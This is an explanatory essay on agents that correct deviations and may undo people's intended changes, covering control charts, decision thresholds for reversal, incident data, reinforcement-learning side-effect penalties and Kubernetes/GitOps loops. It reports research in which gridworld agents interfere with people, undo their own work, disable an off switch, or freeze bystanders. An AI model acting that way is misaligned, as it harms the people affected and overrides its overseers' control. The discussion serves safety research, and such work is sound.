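$$\frac{P(\text{fault}\mid x)}{P(\text{intended}\mid x)} = \frac{P(\text{fault})}{P(\text{intended})}\times\frac{P(x\mid\text{fault})}{P(x\mid\text{intended})}.$$

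The last fraction is 1, so the agent's observation doesn't change the odds. A better sensor or a longer record gives a more accurate estimate of $d$ but still doesn't change the odds.

This is strictly true only of faults and intended changes that have the same size and shape. If a website starts returning errors to half its visitors, an agent can reasonably infer a fault, because hardly anyone would do that deliberately. But this inference relies on knowledge of what people want, which somebody has to supply from outside the readings.

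Hospitals use the same control charts as factories, but they often want to see a signal because it can show that an intended change is working. *Using Quality Improvement Methodology to Standardize Doppler Acquisition* describes a children's heart-ultrasound laboratory that adopted a standard protocol and charted the results. The first special-cause signal came after the meetings that introduced the protocol, and the second after staff had received feedback and the protocol had become part of the laboratory's routine. An agent that restored the earlier state after each signal would have undone the project's changes. In *Streamlining and improving controlled drug dispensary workload in a London teaching hospital*, the charts mark each special cause as an "improvement" or a "concern". These labels were possible only because the staff had decided beforehand that they wanted fewer dispensing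 episodes, though a broken ordering system would also have lowered the count.

The direction of a change also misled people at MongoDB, a database company. *The Use of Change Point Detection to Identify Software Performance Regressions* (Daly, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes how the company looks for changes in the speed of its product. The paper's model treats each measurement as a constant level of performance plus noise, and doesn't represent whether anyone wanted the level to change. An earlier system compared results with a fixed threshold and flagged only slowdowns. Over five months it produced 2,393 tickets, about 1% of them useful. Its replacement, which looks for shifts in either direction, flagged 178 versions of the software in three months, and more than two-thirds of them involved issues that staff thought worth tracking.

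The new method greatly reduced noise, but a staff member still reviews what it finds and decides what to do. Some apparent improvements turned out to be bugs. In one case, the software had become faster because it had stopped performing an important check.

### How quickly a wanted shift disappears

Suppose a principal shifts the process by $d$, and an agent with gain $g$ has no information about intent. Each correction leaves a fraction $1-g$ of the shift that was there before, as with any constant offset, so the part of the wanted shift that remains after $k$ corrections is, on average,

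$$d(1-g)^k.$$

With a gain of 0.2, half the shift is gone after about three corrections and only 11% is left after ten. A gain of 0.1, a sensible default for a process of unknown type, leaves 35% after ten. The amounts left at each reading add up to $d/g$, so at a gain of 0.2 the principals get the equivalent of five readings at the full change, however long they leave the dial where they set it.

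The agent can also cause trouble when the principals end a temporary change. After ten corrections at a gain of 0.2, the agent has moved its own setting by 89% of $d$ in the opposite direction. If the principals now turn the dial back, the output misses the target by the same amount in that direction. The agent has turned an intended change into a fault, which it needs another ten corrections to remove.

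An agent that waits for an alarm treats large and small shifts differently. On a Shewhart chart with limits three standard deviations either side of the target, the average number of readings before an alarm (the average run length) is

$$\text{ARL}(\delta) = \frac{1}{1-[\Phi(3-\delta)-\Phi(-3-\delta)]},$$

where $\delta$ is the shift in standard deviations and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The expression in square brackets is the probability that a reading stays inside the limits. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, gives the values in the second and third columns of the table below. The third is for a Cusum chart, which accumulates successive deviations, less a small allowance, and signals when the sum passes a limit. The last column multiplies the shift by the Shewhart run length. It measures how much of a deliberate improvement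 the principals enjoy, in total, if the agent restores the old level at the first alarm.

| Shift (standard deviations) | Readings to alarm, Shewhart | Readings to alarm, Cusum | Total benefit before reversal, Shewhart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 370.4 | 465.4 | none |
| 0.5 | 155.2 | 38.0 | 78 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 13 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 5 |

The agent reverses large improvements soonest. It undoes a three-standard-deviation improvement after two readings on average, so the principals get about a seventh of the total benefit they would have got from a one-standard-deviation improvement before the agent undid it. A chart should react this way to faults, since large faults do the most damage.

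The Cusum chart has fewer false alarms than the Shewhart chart and detects a shift of one standard deviation about four times as fast. In the chapter's example, which uses computer-generated readings with a standard deviation of 5, the mean rises from 50 to 56.5 at the eighth reading. No reading leaves the Shewhart limits, but the Cusum chart signals at the twelfth reading and gives an estimate of 55.19 for the new mean. An automated process would then lower its setting by 5.19, which removes about 80% of the shift. The calculation is the same whether the rise was an accident or a deliberate change by the process engineers.

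### When reversing is worth the risk

Let $p$ be the probability that a change is a fault, given that the agent has received an alarm about it. Leaving a fault in place costs $C_F$, and undoing a wanted change costs $C_W$. If the agent leaves the change alone, its expected loss is $pC_F$. If it reverses the change, its expected loss is $(1-p)C_W$. It should therefore reverse when

$$pC_F > (1-p)C_W, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_W}{C_F+C_W}.$$

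This applies the theory of decisions with unequal error costs that Charles Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001).

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. People make 1,000 changes to a system, and 2% of them, or 20, are faulty. A detector flags 90% of the faulty changes and 5% of the 980 good ones. That makes 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so

$$p = \frac{18}{18+49} \approx 0.27.$$

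The detector correctly classifies 95% of intended changes and 90% of faults, but nearly three-quarters of its alarms are for intended changes.

Suppose leaving a fault costs five times as much as undoing a wanted change. The agent should then reverse a change whenever $p$ exceeds one-sixth, so it should act on these alarms. If wrongly undoing one change costs 1, reversing every flagged change costs 59, made up of 49 for the false alarms and 10 for the two faults the detector missed. Never reversing anything costs 100. If the cost ratio is only 2 to 1, the threshold rises to one-third and the agent should leave the flagged changes alone, because reversing them costs 53 and never reversing anything costs 40. The break-even ratio is 49 to 18, or about 2.7 to 1, so a designer needs to know whether the actual ratio is above or below that figure to decide whether the agent should act.

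Improving the detector's sensitivity barely helps. Catching all 20 faulty changes would raise $p$ only to 0.29, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 0.42. Axelsson (1999) made the same argument about programs that look for intruders on computer networks. Real intrusions are so rare among the events on a network that, on his assumptions, most alarms will be false unless the false alarm rate is around one in 100,000, which he calls "perhaps unattainably low".

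Corrective agents face a harder problem, because many of their false alarms aren't caused by noise. If 5% of good changes are meant to move the measurement that the detector monitors, a perfect detector will flag all of them because they worked. More averaging or better instruments can't push the false alarm rate below 5%.

The rule also assumes that the agent must either reverse a change or leave it alone. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes a third option for the same base-rate problem, waiting a set time after a signal before responding. The expected damage from waiting is $p$ times the damage a fault does in the meantime, so waiting suits cases where damage is slow and a reversal is hard to undo. But more readings of the same output won't make $p$ a better guide to whether the change was intended, so some other evidence has to arrive during the wait.

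### How many changes are faulty

Engineers who run large online services have good reason to suspect changes of causing outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, based on thousands of reports on outages between 2010 and 2017, attributes 37% of the outages to new software releases and 31% to new configuration releases. No other listed cause accounts for more than 9%.

Other companies' figures are lower, partly because they count different things. *How to Fight Production Incidents* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) examines serious incidents in Microsoft Teams. Code bugs caused 27.0% of the 152 incidents in the sample and configuration bugs caused 12.5%, according to Satarin's slides on the study (2023). Together these make up the 39.5% that Tian and colleagues took from the study. Deployment errors caused another 13.2%, which brings the total to just over half. However, a bug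 may have been in the code for years before it caused an incident, so not all of these incidents came from a recent change. The study also covers only one product and leaves out about 35% of incidents because their reports were incomplete.

Undoing a change was often the right response. Rolling back to an earlier version ended 22.4% of all the incidents and 47% of those due to configuration bugs, and it was much faster than writing a fix. Newer studies are consistent with this but don't give a comparable total. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), also about Microsoft, attributes 21.5% of incidents to code bugs. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) finds that at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, changes made in response to incidents were 4.6 times more likely than other changes to concern server configuration.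 This suggests that configuration often contributes to incidents, although engineers may also edit it simply because doing so can prevent another one.

An agent should still not treat each change as a probable fault. The Google figure is the probability that a change caused a given outage. An agent looking at a change needs the probability that this change is faulty, which depends on how many changes people make. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes a large, unnamed technology company whose engineers submit tens of thousands of code changes a day. Even if a thousand of those changes caused outages in a year, that would be fewer than one in 3,000.

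*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) found that about 2.4% of the roughly 175,000 changes the bank ING recorded to its systems in one year caused an incident in the two most urgent categories. The true share could be higher, since the study relied on staff to name the responsible change in the incident record. The share also rises with a looser definition of a fault. *RippleGUItester* (2026) reports that 11,910 of 97,347 changes to the Firefox browser (12.2%) introduced a new bug, not counting bugs that nobody found or traced. Even so, about seven in eight changes had no known bug, and for many of the rest the developers would have wanted a repair that kept the useful part.

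ING's experience also shows how hard it is to predict which changes will be bad. Its existing rules scored each planned change for risk, but only 4% of the changes they classed as high-risk went on to cause a serious incident, less than twice the rate for changes in general. Three machine-learning models did about as well, with 2 to 5%. At 4%, the decision rule would justify stopping every flagged change only if an incident did at least 24 times as much harm as holding up a good change, which may be true of some bank systems but won't be true of all of them.

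Kapel and colleagues preferred the model with a "weighted recall" of 0.91, compared with 0.56 for the old rules. The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks, because weighted recall as they define it is the proportion of all changes that the model classifies correctly. A model that flagged nothing would score about 0.98, or roughly 0.9 with the extra weight they give to severe incidents. They sensibly recommend using the scores to rank changes for closer attention rather than as a yes-or-no signal.

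Suspecting a change is less risky when there is already clear harm. If customers are getting errors, the agent knows that some fault exists, and the 68% figure is a reason to look first at recent changes. If the agent sees only a shift in some measurement, that shift may be the purpose of the change. Treating every change as a fault would amount to a permanent ban on changes. The unnamed technology company used to ban changes during major revenue events such as the holiday season. It accepts that the bans reduced risk, but it has moved away from them because they held up its developers' work.

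### Evidence from outside the output

To do better than the base rate, an agent needs evidence that is more common with faults than with wanted changes, or the reverse. The time a shift began is the easiest evidence to obtain and among the weakest. *Aegis*, by Yan, Hsieh and colleagues, describes a program that traces failures in the management software of Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to the change responsible. They found that matching failures to changes made around the same time did not work, because "there is almost always some change right before a fault spike". Slow detection makes this worse. At a company that makes 10,000 changes a day, an alarm that comes ten minutes late leaves about 70 candidates. MongoDB's method needs several results after a shift to detect it, so its alerts typically come five or six days late.

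Timing is more useful when combined with scope. Azure's engineers release a change in stages. An urgent fix might reach 46 regions in five batches, six to eight hours apart. If failures rise in the regions that have the new version and stay flat in the others, the change is a likely cause, because a coincidence in timing alone would not produce that pattern. Aegis also uses the dependencies between parts of the system. A service that publishes disk images plays no part in deleting virtual machines, so Aegis doesn't attribute failed deletions to it. Following the dependencies can also lead to a distant cause. In December 2021, customers' attempts to delete virtual machines began to fail because of a change to a separate networking service.

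Yan and colleagues report that Aegis is right about 80% of the time when it flags a change as bad, and that it catches about 80% of bad changes. When it detects one, it alerts the responsible team and can pause the rest of the release, which limits the damage without undoing anything. Identifying bad changes would be harder if several faults occurred at once. In Tian and colleagues' test, where faults overlap by design, 39% to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, were compatible with more than one active fault.

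Timing and scope help establish which change produced a shift, but not whether anyone wanted the shift. Aegis largely avoids this question because it monitors failed and slow requests, which are almost never the aim of a change. But engineers sometimes cut power to equipment as a planned drill, and the resulting failures look like effects of whatever change is in progress. Aegis needs a separate step that uses information about these drills to discard the false matches.

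Authorship is more direct evidence of intent. If every authorised change leaves a record with a name on it, an unrecorded change is probably an accident or an intrusion. A record is much weaker evidence that a change is sound. ING requires approval for each change before release, yet about 4,000 of its recorded changes caused serious incidents. Authorship may also help somewhat to predict risk. In ING's preferred model, the most influential features were the text describing the change, the item it altered and the teams involved. But few of the changes the model flagged caused incidents, so this information was of limited use.

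The most useful evidence is what the author expected to happen. Suppose the person who makes a change states that it will move the output by $m$. The agent takes $n$ readings afterwards, finds their mean $\bar{x}$, and calculates the part of the shift that the statement leaves unexplained:

$$u = \bar{x} - r - m.$$

If the noise has standard deviation $s$, this estimate has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. If the stated effect is a rise of $2s$ and the agent takes nine readings, the standard error is $s/3$. A mean of $2.1s$ above the old level agrees with the statement, and the agent should leave it alone. If the mean is $3.5s$ above, the unexplained part is $1.5s$, or 4.5 standard errors, so something else has probably happened, and the agent should remove at most $1.5s$. Without the statement, the agent could not have separated the wanted part of the shift from the unwanted part. Agreement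 also lowers the probability of a fault, $p$. If agreement is ten times as common among good changes as among faulty ones, $p$ falls from 0.27 to about 0.04.

The same comparison works without numbers. Nobody at Cloudflare expected tighter database permissions to make websites fail, so the errors could not have been part of the plan. The skipped check at MongoDB would look suspicious if the change's author had not mentioned speed, even though faster software is normally welcome. *Challenges and Solutions to Build a Data Pipeline to Identify Anomalies* (2021) describes a team that traced a mid-2020 spike in its systems' performance data to a product bug. The team kept its definition of normal behaviour, so the detector continued to classify such readings as anomalies. After a known improvement, the team would review whether its old examples of anomalies were still anomalous. Engineers had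 to choose between these responses because a shift of this kind "may or may not be expected".

A vague statement of an intended change gives the agent little to compare with what it observes. In *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026), engineers updated the software behind an automated parking service with stability patches, performance improvements and changes to how it scheduled its work. One service had used between 22% and 52% of its processor's capacity, but after the update its usage kept dropping to zero and rising to nearly 100%. Three detectors registered the shift, and ten minutes after the update the system raised an alarm and recommended retraining on the new behaviour. New scheduling rules might well produce bursts of work with idle periods between them, but so might a bug that makes the service stall and then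 catch up. Retraining would be right in the first case, but in the second it would teach the system to accept a fault as normal. Knowing how much processor use the engineers expected would have helped distinguish the two cases more than adding another detector.

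## Choosing the state that a learning agent tries to preserve

Puppet restarted Reddit's autoscaler because somebody had given it a configuration to enforce, but an agent that learns by trial and error can come to preserve a state that nobody told it to preserve. Researchers used small simulated worlds to work out how this happens, mostly between 2018 and 2020, while trying to make such agents more careful.

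### A penalty for side effects

In reinforcement learning, a designer gives an agent numerical rewards, and the agent learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much reward as possible. It is easy to reward a robot for crossing a room. It is much harder to list everything the robot should leave alone on the way, such as a vase in its path. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, avoid the list by subtracting a general penalty for changing the world. At each step the agent receives

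$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $s_{t+1}$ the state that follows action $a_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ a baseline state, $d$ a measure of how far the two states differ, and $\beta$ the weight on the penalty. (Here $r$ is not the reference state and $s$ is not the size of the noise.) With a suitable weight, the agent will walk around the vase, which costs it little time, but will still break eggs to make an omelette, because it can't earn that reward in any other way.

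The baseline acts as the agent's reference state. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

The designer also has to choose the measure $d$. A simple choice is unreachability, which is how hard it is to get from the present state back to the baseline. It reaches its maximum after any irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase pays nothing extra for breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by adding up everything that the agent has made harder to reach. The reachability of state $y$ from state $x$ is

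$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{N_\pi(x;y)}\right],$$

where $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the journey takes under policy $\pi$ and $\gamma_r$ is a discount factor no greater than 1. Reachability is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if there is no route. Relative reachability is then the average loss over all states in the set $S$:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

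With $\gamma_r = 1$ (no discounting), the agent is penalised for making states unreachable but not for delays. Attainable utility preservation replaces the individual states with a set of reward functions and penalises any change in how well the agent could do on them. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied this method to larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life and found that a single randomly generated reward function was enough to prevent many side effects.

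### The sushi and the vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the combinations in gridworlds, simulated worlds laid out like a small game board. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for getting to a goal square. It can knock the sushi off the belt on the way, but doing so doesn't get it there any sooner. An agent trained without a penalty left the sushi alone most of the time. An agent trained with a penalty that used a starting-state baseline and either relative reachability or attainable utility learned to knock the sushi off the belt.

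This follows from the formula. Suppose this world has 100 possible states and the sushi is uneaten in 60 of them. Once the person eats it, the agent can't reach any of those 60, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of 0.6, even though the agent didn't eat the sushi. By taking the sushi off the belt, the agent keeps many of those states reachable. If the baseline is inaction, the person also eats the sushi in the comparison world, so the 60 states are unreachable in both worlds and the penalty is zero.

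Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour interference. If the diner is one of the agent's principals, the agent has blocked an intended change because of a penalty meant to make the agent harmless.

The inaction baseline causes a different problem. In another gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With an inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability, the agent rescued the vase, collected the points and put the vase back on the belt. In the comparison world, where the agent did nothing, the vase is broken. If the agent would need five steps to break the rescued vase and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, each state with a broken vase is about 5% less reachable than in the comparison world. The penalty is small, but it applies at every remaining step unless the agent puts the vase back, and the agent has already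 collected its reward. Krakovna and colleagues call this behavior, in which the agent mistakenly undoes its own work, offsetting.

The stepwise baseline prevented both behaviours. Once the agent has rescued the vase, the comparison world also contains an intact vase, so the agent is penalised for each change only once.

The table also includes a third gridworld, in which the agent has to push a box out of its way. The shortest route permanently jams the box in a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable.

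| Measure of deviation | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction | Jams the box? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Neither | Offsets if discounted | Neither | Yes, with every baseline |
| Relative reachability | Interferes | Offsets, unless undiscounted and counting only losses | Neither | No |
| Attainable utility | Interferes | Offsets, though not always when counting only losses | Neither | No |

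Unreachability seems to pass the sushi test with a starting-state baseline, but only because the belt never runs backwards. The agent can't restore the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum and can't influence the agent's choices. On the podcast AXRP, Krakovna called this an artefact of the gridworld and said she would have expected the measure to cause interference.

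The choice between counting only losses and counting every change also affected whether people could stop the agent. In another gridworld, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise end the episode before it reached its goal. With an inaction baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility led the agent to disable the switch when they counted only losses, but not when they counted every change. This is presumably because staying on lets the agent reach more than it could after being shut down, and gains aren't penalized when only losses count. But counting every change also penalizes improvements, so an agent would be penalized for repairing a crashed server.

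### When an agent should undo its own actions

Krakovna and colleagues first recommended the stepwise baseline, but later changed their minds. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under a stepwise penalty that includes future effects, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door. From then on, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the broken vase is part of the baseline and the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Similarly, the penalty would give an agent that switched off an autoscaler before a migration no reason to switch it on again afterwards.

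So an agent should sometimes undo its own actions. It should close the door, because the open door was only a way to get out, but it should not put the vase back on the belt, because saving the vase was the purpose of the task. The stepwise baseline discourages both reversals, while the baseline of inaction from the beginning encourages both. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using inaction from the beginning and changing the task reward so that the agent earns points for every moment the vase is intact, instead of once for the rescue.

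Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, 2021) raise three objections to this. Many tasks have no clear finishing point. A reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the side effects of the finished state. And an agent that keeps earning reward after it has finished has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that the field needs a new baseline. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), among others, still uses the stepwise baseline, because that baseline penalizes each action only once and does not penalize doing nothing.

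The stepwise baseline has an advantage for a corrective agent that these gridworlds don't test. It includes everything that has happened up to the last step, so once a principal completes a change, the penalty gives the agent no reason to reverse it. But a fault becomes part of the baseline just as quickly, and then only the task reward can give the agent a reason to repair it.

### Responsibility for what people do

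The person at the end of the belt would have eaten the sushi whatever the agent did, but people often react to what an agent does. Suppose an agent moves a vase closer to somebody, who then breaks it. If the designer holds the agent responsible, the agent could be penalized for anything people nearby might do, and it can reduce that risk by restraining them. Safety researchers call this tendency clinginess. If the designer excuses the agent for anything people choose to do, the agent can avoid the penalty by getting people to do the damage for it. A rule between these extremes would have to distinguish somebody who breaks a vase at gunpoint from somebody who breaks it for their own reasons, and writing one seems to require judging which kinds of influence are acceptable.

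The choice of baseline partly determines whether an agent is penalized for reactions to its actions, even if the designer has not considered the question. Under the stepwise baseline, a reaction that comes several steps after the agent's action is already part of the comparison world, so the agent is not penalized for it unless the penalty for the action included a prediction of the reaction. Under inaction from the beginning, the reaction never happens in the comparison world, so the agent is penalized for it. The stepwise baseline, which prevents offsetting, therefore gives the agent more opportunity for manipulation.

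One reply is that an agent held responsible for people's reactions might avoid influencing people rather than restrain them, because restraining them is a large change to the world. Whether the reply holds depends on how change is measured. Relative reachability counts the states that the agent can reach, and the agent may still be able to reach the same states after confining a person.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which assistants restrained people for a different reason. Each five-by-five grid contained an assistant, the user it served and a bystander. The researchers trained some assistants to infer the user's goal and help achieve it, and others to increase the user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions affected what happened over the next three steps. None of the assistants had a side-effect penalty.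 Depending on the assistant's abilities and objective, the bystander had less empowerment than with a randomly acting assistant in 27 to 96% of layouts.

The highest figure came from assistants that inferred the user's goal and could freeze the bystander for three steps at a time. Without the power to freeze, these assistants had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 58% of layouts. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal, and froze the bystander to remove that noise. Assistants trained on empowerment froze the bystander much less, probably because their training objective already assumed a bystander who moved at random. Adding the power to freeze barely changed how often they reduced the bystander's empowerment, which went from 31% to 27% of layouts.

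The paper's definition includes any loss of empowerment, however small, so an assistant with no real effect could score close to 50% by chance. Most of the reported rates are not far above that, apart from the 96%. In a follow-up, the researchers trained assistants to increase the empowerment of the user and the bystander equally. This raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user earned less reward with the new assistants.

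### A formal definition of interference

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues asks why side effects matter at all. Its answer is that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same environment, and a broken vase can't hold flowers. The agent therefore receives an extra reward for keeping possible future tasks achievable:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right].$$

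Each future task $i$ is to reach a particular goal state. $F(i)$ is the probability of the task, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps needed to reach its goal from state $s$. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 when the present task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that.

This reward encourages interference, because some possible future tasks involve the sushi. The paper's definition of interference imagines an agent with no task. Let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total extra reward, discounted over time, that the agent can expect from following policy $\pi$ from the starting state $s_0$, and let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy such as doing nothing. An interference incentive exists if there is some policy $\pi_{\text{int}}$ for which

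$$W_{\pi_{\text{int}}}(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

In other words, an agent that has been given nothing to do should have no reason to do anything except follow the default.

The paper gives an example with two states, which can stand for food on a table (state 0) and food that somebody has eaten (state 1). If the agent does nothing, the world moves to state 1 and stays there. If it intervenes, the world stays in state 0, from which state 1 is still one step away. The agent has an incentive to intervene whenever

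$$F(0) > (1-\gamma)F(1).$$

If the food stays on the table, the agent can still do future tasks that need it there as well as tasks that need it gone, so it has an incentive to take the food away from the person under almost any mixture of future tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this incentive disappears only if tasks that need the food gone are at least 100 times as likely as tasks that need it on the table.

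To remove the incentive, Krakovna and colleagues simulate a second agent that has followed the baseline policy from the beginning. The real agent earns the reward for a future task only when both agents have reached the goal, so $\gamma^{N_i}$ becomes $\gamma^{\max(N_i, N'_i)}$, where $N'_i$ is the number of steps the second agent needs. The maximum is at least $N'_i$, so no policy can earn more than the baseline does. This proves that there is no interference incentive if the world is deterministic (has no randomness). The method then creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

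In the sushi world, adding the simulated partner reduced the agent's interference from every episode to none. When a neural network estimated the rewards, interference fell from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. In the largest world, which was too big for the exact method, the neural-network version reduced side effects from 3 per episode to about 1.

The proof fails once chance is involved. An appendix to *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* gives the example of a person who walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. A future task needs the vase, and the few steps it takes can be ignored. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives with probability 0.9 in the real room and, independently, with probability 0.9 in the simulated one, so both survive with probability 0.81. If the agent blocks the person, the real vase always survives and the probability that both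 survive rises to 0.9, which again gives the agent a reason to interfere.

A fix suggested in the appendix is to give both rooms the same random events, so that the simulated person knocks over the vase exactly when the real one would. Both policies then earn 0.9, so the incentive disappears. This is possible in a simulator, but nobody can rerun the real world with the same chance events.

### When doing nothing is undefined or disastrous

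In a gridworld, doing nothing is one of the moves the agent can choose. Krakovna told AXRP that it is much less clear what doing nothing means in the real world. If it means that the agent has been idle since the beginning, comparing the actual world with that idle world becomes less relevant the longer the agent has been working. People would also probably replace a machine that did nothing, so the comparison world would contain some other agent whose behaviour the designer would have to predict.

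For some agents, doing nothing is dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a car on a motorway, which will probably crash if its driving system stops acting. Krakovna and colleagues note in their 2018 paper that such a system would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the stepwise baseline is a crash, in which the coffee would spill anyway. People install corrective agents because things go wrong without them, so many of these agents are in a similar position.

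The same problem affects the future-tasks method. Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, imagine that a hostile AI system will destroy the world unless the agent prevents it. The simulated partner does nothing, so in its world every future task becomes impossible. The real agent then earns no extra reward whatever it does, even if it has stopped the hostile system, so the method doesn't discourage it from causing side effects. They ran no experiment, but the conclusion follows from the formula. It also applies to less extreme cases. If a building would have burned down without the agent, an agent that puts out the fire can smash the contents without penalty.

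Lindner and colleagues argue that in environments where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, as in weather, any action will lead to a state very different from the baseline. With a large $\beta$ the agent then does nothing, and with a small one it may cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from harmless disturbance.

A designer can instead choose a baseline action that is known to be safe. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, extend attainable utility preservation to language-model agents in this way. Several weaker models score each possible action, and the penalty is the total difference between their scores for that action and their scores for the baseline action. The weight on the penalty rises after a harmful outcome and falls after a harmless one:

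$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha),$$

where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ the rate of harm that the designer will accept, and $\eta$ the size of the adjustment. They prove that the long-run rate of harm will not exceed $\alpha$, provided that the baseline action is harmless and that a large enough weight always makes the agent choose it.

One test used a text adventure game in which the player must always take some action. The baseline was therefore whichever action involved the fewest ethical violations, as judged by a language model. An unconstrained agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate fell to 10.9% and the reward to 49.0. An agent that always took the baseline action committed no avoidable violations but earned only 35.0.

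This is good evidence that a penalty of this kind can work outside gridworlds, but the method requires a judgement about which actions are harmful, which the earlier penalties were meant to avoid. Krakovna now thinks that such a judgement is probably unavoidable, and that no measure of impact can be useful without some information about what people value. The violations in the game were also things like deception and stealing, so a designer can't infer from a low violation rate whether the agent would leave other people's changes alone.

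A theoretical paper, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), ranks the agent's objectives, placing low impact (measured by a version of attainable utility preservation) below deferring to people and keeping the off switch available. This ranking should prevent the agent from disabling its off switch to keep the world as it was.

Another possible baseline is what would happen if the agent handed control to a person. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a proposal by Vanessa Kosoy to judge an agent against one that always delegates to a human. Kosoy proposed this as a standard of performance, not a side-effect penalty, but it would suit many corrective agents better than inaction does. A driving system would be compared with a human driver instead of a car with no driver, and an autoscaler with an engineer managing the servers by hand. An engineer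 who had planned a migration would leave the migrated servers running, so an agent that terminated them would depart from the baseline. Using this baseline would require the agent to predict what the person would do or to ask them.

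## Keeping written specifications from overriding newer changes

Most corrective agents in everyday use compare a system with a file that describes how it should be, rather than with a simulated world, as an agent in a gridworld does. They keep changing the system to match the file, even after the people who wrote it want something else.

### How a desired-state system works

Puppet, which restarted Reddit's autoscaler in the middle of a migration, is one of many desired-state systems. People store a description of the condition they want, and a program keeps comparing the live system with the description and removing any difference. Kubernetes, which runs software across groups of machines, works the same way. Suppose a team wants three copies of a web server. An engineer submits a short file containing the line `replicas: 3`, and Kubernetes stores the number. A program called a controller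 then repeats these steps:

1. Read the stored number of copies.
2. Count the copies that are running.
3. Start more copies if there are too few, or stop some if there are too many.
4. Wait until either number changes, then begin again.

If a machine fails at night and takes one copy with it, the controller starts a replacement elsewhere without waking anybody.

Many teams add a second loop, an arrangement known as GitOps. They keep the file in Git, which records every version of it, and run another program, such as Argo CD, that compares the file with what Kubernetes has stored. The second loop removes unrecorded drift. If an engineer raises a memory limit while looking for a bug and forgets to lower it, the loop restores the recorded limit. It also keeps the file accurate, so the team can rebuild the system from it after a disaster.

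Suppose the engineer expects a rush of customers and uses a direct command to raise the number of copies from three to ten. The command changes the number stored in Kubernetes, so the controller starts seven more copies. The file in Git still contains the number three. If the team has set Argo CD to correct differences automatically, it changes the stored number back to three, and the controller stops seven copies as the customers arrive.

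The first loop did not undo the engineer's change because the change altered that loop's reference state, but the second loop's reference state stayed the same. In a system with several loops, a manual change lasts only if someone also makes it in the description that the outermost loop reads.

Teams can avoid overwriting such changes. If the file has never specified the number of copies, Kubernetes keeps whatever number people or an automatic scaler have set. Deleting that line from an existing file, however, can reset the number to the default of one. Argo CD can display differences without correcting them. With the server-side apply option, Kubernetes also records which person or program manages each field of a description. If a second program then applies a file with a different value for that field, Kubernetes rejects the request and reports a conflict, unless the request includes an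 instruction to override.

These measures are needed because comparing a description with a system doesn't show which of them changed. An agent can find out if it keeps a copy of the last state in which the two agreed. If only the description has changed since then, somebody has probably asked for something new, and the agent should apply the change. If both have changed, overwriting either could destroy something that a principal wanted. If only the system has changed, the cause may be a fault or an intended change that nobody recorded, and the saved copy won't show which.

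### Stale instruction files

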